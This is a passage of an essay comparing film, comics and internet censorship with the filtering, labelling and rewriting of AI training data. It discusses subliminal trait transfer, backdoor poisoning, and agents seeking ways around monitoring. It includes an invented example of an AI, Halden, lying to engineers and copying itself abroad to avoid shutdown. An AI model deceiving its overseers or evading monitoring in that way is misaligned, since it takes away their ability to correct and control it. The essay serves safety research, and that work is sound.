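Comics writers could sometimes get around the Comics Code just by changing a word. The 1971 Code allowed vampires and werewolves because they came from respectable literature, but it didn't allow zombies, so Marvel called its zombies "zuvembies". Artists who wanted to draw sex and drugs openly published underground comics, such as Robert Crumb's *Zap* (1968), and sold them in shops that stocked posters and drug paraphernalia instead of going through wholesalers.

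Hinting gets past reviewers who judge a work by what it shows, but the hint only works if the audience can supply the rest. From a censor's point of view, this limits the damage. Someone who had never heard of gay men would have learned nothing about them from a scented card, and hints could not have made *Crossfire* a film condemning the murder of a man for being gay.

Marvel got zombies past the Comics Code by calling them "zuvembies". A blocklist for depictions of AI can miss stories in the same way, even when nobody is trying to get around it. A story about a treacherous machine that everyone calls "the Mind" may contain none of the listed words. Tice and colleagues designed their list around a labelled sample, so that sample can't be used to measure how many other stories the list missed.

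### The appeal of forbidden things

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people want a freedom more when they feel someone is taking it away. He called this reactance. Worchel and Arnold (1973) found that students wanted to hear a speech more once they learned it had been censored.

Warning labels can have a similar effect. Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009) showed 310 Dutch children and teenagers descriptions of invented video games with varying age ratings and content labels, and asked how much they wanted to play each one. Labeling a game as violent or for people older than them made it more attractive to them. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack (1996) had found much the same with warnings on violent television films.

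These experiments measured interest, which takes no effort to express. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on warnings about distressing material and found a weaker pattern. The warnings did not reliably put people off and attracted them only in some circumstances.

Library records are better evidence because borrowing a book takes some effort. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared American library loans of banned books with loans of similar unbanned books. After the bans, borrowing of the banned books rose by about 12 percent relative to the others. But Marcelo Goncalves and colleagues (2024) studied the school bans of 2021–22 and found that interest in the banned books hardly changed, either nationally or within states.

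Publicity probably explains the difference. A few bans became national news, but most banned titles were obscure before the ban and stayed obscure afterwards. A school ban also leaves the book in shops and public libraries, so a curious teenager can still get it much more easily than a child in 1955 could get an unapproved horror comic.

### Access without interest, and habits interrupted

Most people may not care about blocked content. China's government blocks many foreign news sites, but when Chen and Yang (2019) ran the experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, anyone could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a user's traffic through another country. They tested what would happen if the VPN were free.

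Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, excluded the 331 who already used a tool to bypass internet censorship, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to one of the best such tools. Of the students who received only access, 55 percent ever activated it. In the same period, 86 percent of students who won a free subscription to a video-streaming service activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5 percent of the students who actively used the tool regularly read foreign news. Active users spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook.

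Another group got both access and encouragement. For two months they received newsletters about foreign news sites, which didn't change their reading. For the next two months they could earn $2.50 a time by taking quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the tool began spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. They kept reading after the quizzes stopped, and about 23 percent of the group later paid to keep the tool. They also became more sceptical of the government. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

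Fear of the authorities was probably not what had kept the students away, since $2.50 is unlikely to overcome a serious fear. They seem to have underestimated the value of news they had never read. However, these were elite students, and about a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey.

People reacted very differently when the government took away something they already used. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) counted posts that users had tagged with a mainland location, because anyone still posting there had to evade the block. Daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53 percent carried on. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in one day.

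Few of these people were looking for politics. Almost 80 percent of the first accounts followed by new Twitter users in the sample belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But a VPN opens every blocked site at once. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages jumped, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. The Wikipedia figures include readers outside China, but the increase coincided with the block. In APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts attributes the rush to the sudden loss of entertainment. A crisis can have the same effect. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that people who got around the block during the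 pandemic also read long-censored material unrelated to the virus.

People seldom miss what they never had, but many will go to some trouble to keep a habit that has no good substitute. Reactance also requires people to notice the restriction. Some of Chen and Yang's students noticed in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist*, and they started spending more time on it. A censor who wants to avoid these reactions should restrict material early and quietly. Even then, suppliers with something to sell may find another way to reach people, as tobacco companies did when they moved their advertising.

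By that standard, a filter on pretraining data is close to ideal. A model has no habits before training, it can't skip parts of the data, and the corpus doesn't identify the missing documents. Reactance and indifference therefore have no counterpart in training. Users may still react, for instance by switching to a competitor's model if they find that this one knows too little.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

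In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

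Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher. Some of its students gave misaligned answers after training only on lists of numbers in which no human or automated reviewer could have found anything objectionable.

Their explanation depends on the two models having the same origin. Here is a simplified version. Let θ be the weights, or parameters, from which both models start, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the preference. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the number task change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

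s = η JᵀJd.

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s · d = η |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student in the direction that made the teacher love cats. If the student started from different weights, the same direction could mean something else entirely, and the argument would no longer apply.

Some evidence fits the condition that the teacher and student be built on the same model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters in words wrote answers to general instructions. In the more successful of two set-ups, a student built on the same model improved at counting letters by 32.5 percentage points after training on those answers, reaching 59.8 percent. A student built on a different model scored 9.5 percent, almost the same as its control's 9.3 percent.

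But the condition is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how many students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and measured how far those students' preference had risen.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
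|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can also pass between models that don't share an origin, but the effect is usually tiny, and the strongest cases often came after so much training that the student had become worse at predicting ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between related and unrelated models at larger sizes. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none, while a Qwen student trained on the same lists did so in 57 to 80 percent.

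A shared origin seems to matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the chosen words alone. Developers often train students this way. When Tang and colleagues did so, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the effect came from the probabilities of animal names, which the student could learn from even though no animal appeared in the text. This is easier to explain than the number lists, but a filter that checked only the text would have missed it too.

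Nief and colleagues think the channel is fragile. In their experiments it worked only with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained with a standard opening instruction named wolves up to 50 percent of the time with that instruction and about 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. So Nief and colleagues are probably right that the effect is unreliable, but LoRA is probably not the whole explanation.

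A preliminary experiment suggests that removing training data can itself give a model a preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of truly random numbers, without using a teacher model. They estimated which numbers made a model more or less likely to favour elephants, then left chosen numbers out of the training. This changed the model's stated favourite animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, so this is unlikely to happen by accident, but it shows that harmless-looking training documents are little guarantee against unwanted traits.

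For stories about AI, the risk of passing on unwanted traits comes mainly from synthetic documents, because human authors share no weights with the model being trained. If a developer uses one version of its model to write uplifting stories for another, the stories might also transmit the first version's traits, and reading them for signs of bad character would not reveal this. The obvious precaution is to have an unrelated model write the stories. Tice and colleagues did roughly this by using Claude, which is unrelated to the small models they trained. This may not be enough, because other researchers cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that ordinary prose transmits traits between model families better than numbers do.

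### Facts assembled from hints

A filter that removes every direct statement of a fact may leave enough indirect evidence for a model to infer it. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they trained a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. No training example named the city, yet the trained model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning first.

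The models were unreliable at this, especially when the hidden fact was complicated, even though the experimenters had packed the training data with clues. But GPT-4 did better than the weaker GPT-3.5, so a filter that stops today's model from learning a fact might not stop a more capable one trained on the same text. This is a problem for Westover's plan to hide security measures, because removing every description of a monitoring system would still leave clues in job advertisements, complaints from engineers and reports of what the system had caught.

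### Good advice in the wrong place

Sometimes the training text has no hidden content, but the model applies what it learned in the wrong context. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on sensible answers to questions about one subject and tested them on another. For example, a farmer may reasonably choose animals by sex, but an employer should not choose staff that way.

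Each model trained on about 1,000 examples. After training on the farming examples, the models gave misaligned answers to between 29 and 51 percent of questions about the fair treatment of men and women, up from between 0.6 and 3.4 percent. Examples about keeping or sharing research data raised the rate of misaligned answers about people's private data from at most 2.4 percent to between 12 and 31 percent. A third set, about dangerous acts such as animals jumping off cliffs, had a smaller effect on safety advice in two of the models, which already gave bad advice fairly often.

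General alignment tests detected almost none of this. Adding up to 4,000 examples of ordinary safe behaviour did not reliably help with the privacy problem, but about 50 examples of good answers about private data returned the rate to its original level. Bakman and colleagues traced the confusion to questions that the model represents in similar ways, so training that changes how it handles one also changes how it handles the other.

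The researchers had deliberately worded the test questions like the training questions, and rewording the test questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. They found a milder version in an existing dataset, where training on 391 innocent questions about choosing between options made models more willing to unfairly single out groups of people. These results all came from fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrow set of examples. Pretraining data covers both farms and offices, so the confusion may be much rarer there.

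The exception is when a filter removes one of the contexts, such as text about AIs. Human stories praise people who fight to stay alive, and nobody would call those stories misaligned. A model that has read thousands of them and almost nothing about AIs could apply the lesson to its own shutdown. This is speculation, but it fits both the man dying of thirst in Turner's evidence and the misaligned answers that Tice and colleagues' filtered model still gave. If it is right, a modest number of examples about AIs may help more than a stricter filter.

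### Knowledge that returns in use

The last route is text that people give the model to work with after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew little about this biology but did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

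The filtered models' ignorance was hard to undo by training. After the team trained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in 10,000 steps, they were still much more resistant to learning it than models protected by the usual post-training methods. But a prompt could easily supply the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well because they could still understand text about things they had not learned.

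A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped the models from using the passages. But none of the defences tested worked against further training combined with a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but works poorly for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. The results of filtering toxic text and depictions of AI mostly agree with this. Neither filter removed the unwanted tendency, whereas the biology filter lowered some test scores to the level of guessing.

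Westover's filter targets knowledge, so on this view it has a good chance of working in training. Its weakness is that an AI agent with web access can read about its developer's security measures in a few seconds. The filter still helps because searching leaves a record, unlike drawing on knowledge from pretraining. If an agent looks up ways to avoid monitoring during a spreadsheet task, its developer has good reason to investigate.

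An agent with a search tool is in roughly the same position as Chen and Yang's students. It can reach restricted material but needs a reason to look for it. A user's question could provide that reason, as a $2.50 quiz did for the students. So could a goal of the model's own, such as escaping monitoring, and models with that goal are the ones Westover hopes to keep restricted information from.

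## Alternatives to deletion: adding, labelling and rewriting

The Production Code let studios show crime and adultery if the story as a whole condemned them. Breen's office required "compensating moral values", which meant enough good in the story to make up for the evil. A decent character could argue for the right course, or the wrongdoer could repent, suffer or die. This rule helps explain why crime stories still made up half of Hollywood's output after five years of strict enforcement.

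Adding consequences for wrongdoing worked best when they grew out of the plot. In *Scarlet Street* (1945), a cashier murders a woman and lets another man be executed for it. Breen's office accepted the film because guilt torments the cashier for the rest of his life. New York's censors still banned it for a time.

Endings written to satisfy the rule were less convincing. In Somerset Maugham's play *The Letter*, a jury acquits a woman who has murdered her lover, and she has to live with what she did. In the 1940 film, the lover's widow kills her, and because that is also a murder, a policeman stops the widow at the end. The child murderer in *The Bad Seed* outlives her mother on stage, but in the 1956 film she is killed by lightning, which is not a convincing argument against murder. Sometimes the studio removed the crime instead. The hero of Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* shoots his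 first wife and gets away with it, so in the 1940 film she dies in a fall.

In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura in effect tested the rule. He showed 66 nursery-school children a film of a man attacking an inflatable doll. In one version another adult rewarded the man, in a second the adult punished him, and in a third neither happened. Left alone with a doll, the children who had seen the man punished copied him least. Bandura then offered all the children treats for each act they could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. Seeing the man punished had made the children less willing to copy him but had not stopped them from learning how.

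### Stories that changed behaviour

Breen's rule added some good to stories that already contained evil. Broadcasters have also aired whole series that portray a different way of living, and researchers have measured the effects of several.

The largest study concerns Globo, a Brazilian network that wasn't trying to change its viewers. Globo extended its signal across the country over about two decades, and its evening soap operas were enormously popular. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, looked at 115 of them and found that 72 percent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21 percent had one, far fewer than real Brazilian women had. After the signal reached an area, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5 percent of the average.

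Several details suggest that the soap operas contributed to the decline, though Globo could have chosen areas that were already modernising. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no such effect. The decline was larger among women close in age to the main characters. Parents also named their babies after characters. In areas with Globo, there was a 33 percent chance that the 20 most popular names included one from that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5 percent elsewhere.

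*MTV Shuga*, a drama about young people and HIV, was made to change behaviour. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019) invited about 5,000 young adults in Nigeria to screenings and chose at random which venues showed *Shuga*. The other venues showed a different drama, so both groups spent their time the same way. Eight months later, people who had seen *Shuga* were about twice as likely to get an HIV test, and fewer of the women had a sexually transmitted infection. The effects were stronger among viewers who were more involved in the story.

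Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) studied a Rwandan radio soap opera about two communities whose conflict resembled the one between Hutu and Tutsi. For a year, some groups listened to it while others listened to a soap opera about health. The programme about conflict hardly changed listeners' own beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it did change what they thought other people considered normal, for example about intermarriage and speaking up against authority. It also changed how they acted. When Paluck gave each group a radio and tapes to share, the health groups tended to leave them with a local official, while the groups that had heard the programme about conflict argued about it and more often decided to manage them together.

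Well-intended programmes can also have bad effects. Paluck (2010) later tested a similar soap opera in eastern Congo, where some areas also got a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it. Those listeners talked more, but they became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked.

The best-known and most disputed American example is MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that began in 2009. Kearney and Levine (2015) estimated that it reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent, or about a quarter of the total decline over the next year and a half. They compared areas where MTV was already popular with areas where it wasn't, which works only if births in both would otherwise have followed the same trend. *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, 2020) showed that the trends had differed before the series began, and that the same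 method found apparent effects in years when the series didn't exist. The show may have reduced teenage births, but the 4.3 percent figure isn't reliable.

Together with the small benefit of stories about surviving a suicidal crisis, these results are better evidence than anyone has produced for the film and comics codes. Most of the successes involved specific choices, such as taking a test or having another child, and characters the audience could imagine being.

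Paluck's distinction between beliefs and norms is useful for thinking about models, because a model in pretraining learns to predict what an AI would do, which is closer to a perceived norm than to a belief. Rwandan listeners acted on norms they didn't fully share, whereas the models that Baines and colleagues trained on a charter could endorse rules in conversation while no longer following them.

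### One passage, removed or made rarer

Developers have more options than broadcasters, because they can also change the text that is already there. Suppose that a corpus contains this passage, invented for illustration, about an AI called Halden:

> At ten o'clock Halden told the engineers that the backup had failed. It had not. While they searched for the fault, Halden copied itself to a server abroad, and at midnight they switched off an empty machine.

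If the developer deletes the passage, the model won't learn from it that an AI might lie to avoid being switched off, but it also won't learn that engineers should check what that AI tells them. When the model later predicts what an AI in Halden's position would do, it will draw on the remaining data, including text about fugitives and spies.

Down-weighting keeps the passage but makes the model train on it less often. In the earlier toy example, the model resisted shutdown 49 percent of the time before filtering and 31 percent after the developer deleted every scheming AI. If the developer cuts the schemer's weight to a tenth and the other weights increase to make up the difference, the model resists 34 percent of the time. This achieves most of the benefit of deletion, and the model still learns what scheming looks like.

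This assumes that a character's influence depends on how often it appears in training, which may be wrong for distinctive material. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was nearly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on about 20 times as much clean text. A model might still learn a memorable trick like Halden's despite heavy down-weighting. Tice and colleagues tested removing and adding text about AI, but did not test down-weighting it.

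### Labelling

A developer can also leave the passage as it is and mark it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models with 124 million parameters, which were small even then. Software scored every sentence in the corpus, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each. An ordinary model learns a blend of the two kinds of text:

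p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

A model trained with markers learns the two parts separately. When it writes, the developer supplies the "good" marker and gets only the first.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the models' writing was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with markers, which is 92 percent lower. The team also tried to reduce leaks of personal information and badly formatted code. Filtering worked well too, and did better than markers on the code. But on two of the three tasks, it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method did, while markers reduced it only a little.

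Introducing the markers earlier in training worked better. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in about the last tenth. Models trained with markers from the start were also more resistant to prompts designed to provoke bad output, although every model got worse as the attacks continued.

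Scheming is harder to label than toxicity. The first two sentences about Halden are unobjectionable on their own, so the software would have to judge the whole passage. Even with the right label, the model learns the entire scheme, as the children in Bandura's experiment learned to attack the doll. It also learns to produce the scheme when the "bad" marker is present, so anyone who can put that marker in a prompt can ask for it.

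### Rewriting

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and had Llama 3.1 rewrite the moderately harmful ones with an explanation of what was wrong. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and those conversations into articles on ethics. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful text and had the model they trained avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag.

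All their models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, refused nearly every harmful request after ordinary safety training. Differences appeared when the team trained them further on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
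|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Articles on ethics added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

The second row shows a risk of deletion. The model trained only on the safest pages was less safe than the one trained on everything, and Maini and colleagues think it had never learned to recognise harmful material. The later rows are harder to interpret because Llama had already had safety training, so some of the improvement may come from imitating Llama rather than from seeing harmful material in context. The paper's introduction also mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its results section reports no increase.

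Rewriting can also lose information. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the aim as keeping useful facts while presenting the material as risky or inappropriate to act on. One of Maini's examples rewrites a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version opens with a child asking a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that lynching was a painful part of the country's history and connects it to racism, but the opening exchange doesn't mention Duluth or 1920.

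The passage about Halden might become:

> Halden lied to the engineers about the backup so that it could copy itself abroad before they switched it off. The decision was theirs to make, and because of the lie they no longer knew what their own system was doing. Halden could have told them it disagreed and left the decision to them.

A model could learn from this what Halden did, why it was wrong and what to do instead, or it could learn the scheme and miss the criticism. Baines and colleagues cite research in which models trained on documents containing negations failed to learn the negations. The story is also lost, including its last line.

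Explaining why the lie was wrong would give the model a reason to behave that still applies when nobody is watching. In Breen's alternative, the engineers catch Halden and switch it off. If a developer rewrote every such story that way, the model might learn that scheming AIs always fail. It would then have a reason to behave only while it believed this, and a capable model may discover that its developers' monitoring has gaps.

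### Explaining what a model should value

*Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) puts the explanations in separate documents. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues use one model to write many documents about the spec and the reasons behind it. They train a new model on these documents, then on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. The documents are meant to shape what the model learns from the conversations.

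One of their experiments trained models on examples of an assistant preferring cream cheese, which could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. Before this, some models trained on documents that attributed the preference to affordability, and others on documents that attributed it to American values. The experiment tested whether the same cheese examples would then strengthen a different value in each group.

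Baines and colleagues repeated this with six models and proposed a strict test. Let T be how strongly a model shows a value such as favouring affordable things. If the documents change what the model learns from the examples, then

T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0.

Subtracting the third term matters because documents praising affordability could make a model favour it even if cheese played no part. The effect was clearly positive in six of the 12 combinations of model and value, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. So the effect is real in some models, but small and unpredictable.

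The method did much better on scenarios like the blackmail test, where Baines and colleagues confirmed the large drop in misbehaviour that Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported. Baines's team then trained its own versions of Qwen2.5 with some of the conversations reversed to show bad behaviour. With 2 percent reversed, the model misbehaved 31 percent of the time if it had trained on the documents and 65 percent if it had not. With 20 percent reversed, the documents no longer kept misbehaviour below its original level of 67 percent. For a second model, Qwen3, this happened only when 80 percent were reversed.

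Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported that the documents gave steadier protection. But their chart started at about 50 percent misbehaviour with no conversations reversed, while another chart in the same paper showed about 5 percent for the same condition. A model that already misbehaves half the time has less room to get worse, so the steeper decline that Baines and colleagues found is probably more accurate.

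Developers would most like to use documents to teach models behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate. In the invented world of trading voyages, Baines and colleagues described seven clauses of the charter in documents but demonstrated only five in later training. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents gave general descriptions of those two clauses instead of worked examples. In a second experiment, on an invented programming language, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as they practised the others.

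Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried a less direct approach to teaching compassion for animals. Their documents described institutions that took animal welfare into account and got better results, but included no instruction to care about animals, much as Globo's soap operas showed small families without recommending them. The resulting model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for one trained on questions and answers. But the first model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format is better. Its advantage also disappeared after unrelated training, which is a further reason for doubt.

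### Commissioned fiction

The most direct way to counter fictional AIs like HAL 9000 is to add fiction about good ones. Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition, which received a grant from Scott Alexander, set out to supply such fiction in bulk. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook reports that the money went towards generating about a billion tokens.

The first collection consisted of about 5,000 novels. According to Silverbook's progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, language models were bad at ending stories at the right point, so he gave them existing plots. About 2,000 of the plots came from summaries that models wrote of popular out-of-copyright books, and the rest came from a collection of plot summaries. He added three random storytelling devices to each plot.

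For the second collection, Hyperstition wrote 40,000 stories about benevolent beings with an invented name, so that a developer could later tell a model it was one of them. This was meant to avoid the bad reputation of AIs rather than outweigh it. *Special Persona Training*, the second progress report, describes stories in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, each illustrating three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Some principles were hard to write about without a villain, a problem familiar to screenwriters working under Breen. A story against racism seemed to need a racist, and one about preventing human extinction seemed to need what Silverbook calls "Doctor Apocalypse".

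These two collections of fiction worked much less well for Tice and colleagues than their short documents about AIs making specific choices. The stories about invented beings seemed to help slightly, since a model told that it was one of the beings gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered model. But Tice and colleagues had trained the story-trained model on the filtered corpus, so the filtering may explain the difference.

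The comparison also put fiction at a disadvantage. One member of the team guessed that the stories had about a twentieth as much direct description of how the beings should behave as the denser documents did. If so, the stories' 346 million tokens contained about as much relevant material as 17 million tokens of those documents. The short, nearly plotless scenes in *Story Imprinting* passed on their characters' habits, and Anthropic's stories, which Finn compares to the moral tales parents tell children, reduced blackmail. Fiction can therefore work, but perhaps not when good behaviour makes up very little of the text.

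Silverbook became more pessimistic that fiction could efficiently give a model a character. He thought his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well, and suggested trying something closer to television for toddlers. He also doubted that developers should mislead a deployed model into thinking it is an angelic being. That objection seems right, especially if they want the model to be honest.

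### Choosing what to remove by its predicted effect

All these methods require someone to decide which text is harmful, usually by its topic. The results so far suggest that topic is a poor guide. Farming advice can make a model discriminate between men and women, and documents about misaligned AIs can leave it better behaved after post-training. Developers would do better to select text by its effect on the model if they could predict that effect.

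Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to use a forecaster to predict, before fine-tuning, whether a given dataset would make a given model noticeably worse in a given way. They trained 17 models on 32 small datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception.

Leading models did poorly when asked directly to predict failures, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65. The score is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A combined method scored 0.80 on models stronger than any it had learned from. One model inspects the dataset, and a second rates how strongly the dataset pushes towards each failure. A simple formula then combines the ratings with how common the failure is and how the target model already behaves. The formula relied mainly on how strongly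 the data pushed towards its worst failure of any kind.

The team then used the forecasts to choose which of 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations to remove. On multiple-choice tests, this filtering added the least misalignment in three of four models and tied for the least in the fourth, but it did not consistently beat deleting the same number of conversations at random. In longer simulated conversations with one of the models, the score for added misalignment was 0.09 with this filtering and 0.13 without any, a difference that could be due to chance.

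A forecaster that reads the data would also miss a preference hidden in lists of numbers. Chen and colleagues have so far tested only fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples at a time, so nobody knows whether the method would work for pretraining. Testing that would be expensive but possible. Their forecaster improved little after about 1,000 labelled cases, which would take about 60 training runs if each run supplied one case for each of the 16 failures. Tice's team estimates that its models cost about $35,000 each, so 60 runs with models of that size would cost about $2.1 million.

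## Who writes the rules and whom they serve

Before a developer can delete, label or rewrite harmful text, someone has to decide which text is harmful, and that person may have other aims. A pressure group, an industry's leading firms, or a foreign government that controls access to a market can capture a regulator and use it for its own ends. Even a regulator that no outsider has captured can go wrong when its staff follow their own habits and loyalties. Each of these problems has a documented case in film or comics, although some cases look less like capture on closer inspection.

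### Breen and the Legion of Decency

The history published by Flinders University Library describes the American Catholic campaign against indecent films in 1934 as more organised than the familiar story of a popular uprising that made the studios give in. Joseph Breen came to Hollywood in January 1932 to handle publicity for Hays's association, and by August 1933 he was in effect running the office that applied the Production Code. He was also in almost constant contact with Martin Quigley and other prominent Catholics about how to involve the Church. In November the bishops set up a committee on films. In April 1934 it announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from films that offended "decency and Christian morality". In June the association strengthened Breen's office and formally put him in charge of it.

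The organisers only wanted the existing Code enforced. They avoided block booking, the practice of making theatres buy films in batches, so the bishops would not seem to be telling the studios how to run their business. They threatened a boycott more to frighten producers with bad publicity than to reduce ticket sales. The Legion also rated films itself and influenced Breen's office until the 1950s.

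So a man inside the regulator helped arrange the outside pressure that increased his own power. Most of the audience was not Catholic and did not know that Catholics had helped write the Code, because both sides had agreed to keep their role secret. The bishops gained a lasting influence over films. The studios, which paid for Breen's office, had good reason to accept this, because a deal with the Catholic Church made it easier to resist other groups' demands for federal regulation.

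### The comics publishers and their rivals

A few weeks after the Senate hearings of 1954, William Gaines of EC Comics called a meeting of comics publishers. He wanted an association that would work with psychologists to find out whether comics caused delinquency and would head off legislation. According to Comics Forum's *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013), the nine publishers who came began by voting to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles. Gaines, who published *Crime SuspenStories* and *The Vault of Horror*, told them this wasn't what he had in mind and walked out.

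The others formed the association that ran the Comics Code. Its president was John Goldwater, co-publisher of the teenage comedy *Archie*, which a ban on horror would barely affect. The code they adopted that October banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, and Gaines believed his competitors had aimed the title rules at him.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. The public was angry about these comics, and in a Gallup poll that November, 70 percent of respondents said comics deserved part of the blame for teenage crime. Charles Murphy refused to become administrator until members agreed to cancel their horror comics. Thirty-five titles disappeared before the code existed, so Gaines was not the only publisher to lose money. Gaines had also cancelled his own crime and horror comics in September, because distributors were refusing to carry them.

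The conflict of interest was real, however, and it lasted. When Marvel asked for approval of its Spider-Man story about drugs, the administrator was ill, so Goldwater stood in for him and rejected a competitor's comic. When the association discussed a new code in the 1980s, Nyberg reports, Archie and a publisher of Disney comics wanted to keep the 1971 version. A code designed for the youngest readers burdened them much less than it did a publisher that wanted older readers.

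Dell is a counterexample. It was the largest comics publisher, with sales of 435 million copies in 1953, and it never joined the association. Its head, George Delacorte, complained that the association would regulate questionable comics rather than eliminate them, and he didn't want Dell's name to help sell other publishers' inferior work. Goldwater accused Dell of shirking its duty to the public. Some people took the missing seal as a sign that Dell's comics were bad, so from March 1955 Dell printed a "Pledge to Parents" in them, promising clean entertainment.

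A committee in Cincinnati that rated comics every year found something objectionable in 105 of 203 comics with the seal in 1956, but in only 10 of 65 without it. This comparison is not a fair test of the code, because wholesalers refused unapproved comics from almost everyone except Dell and the publisher of *Classics Illustrated*, which both published wholesome material anyway. But it does show that parents could not rely on the seal to find the cleanest comics. A big publisher with a good reputation could set a stricter standard for itself and stay in business, but EC was too small and too notorious to survive outside the association.

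### The German consul and the Chinese market

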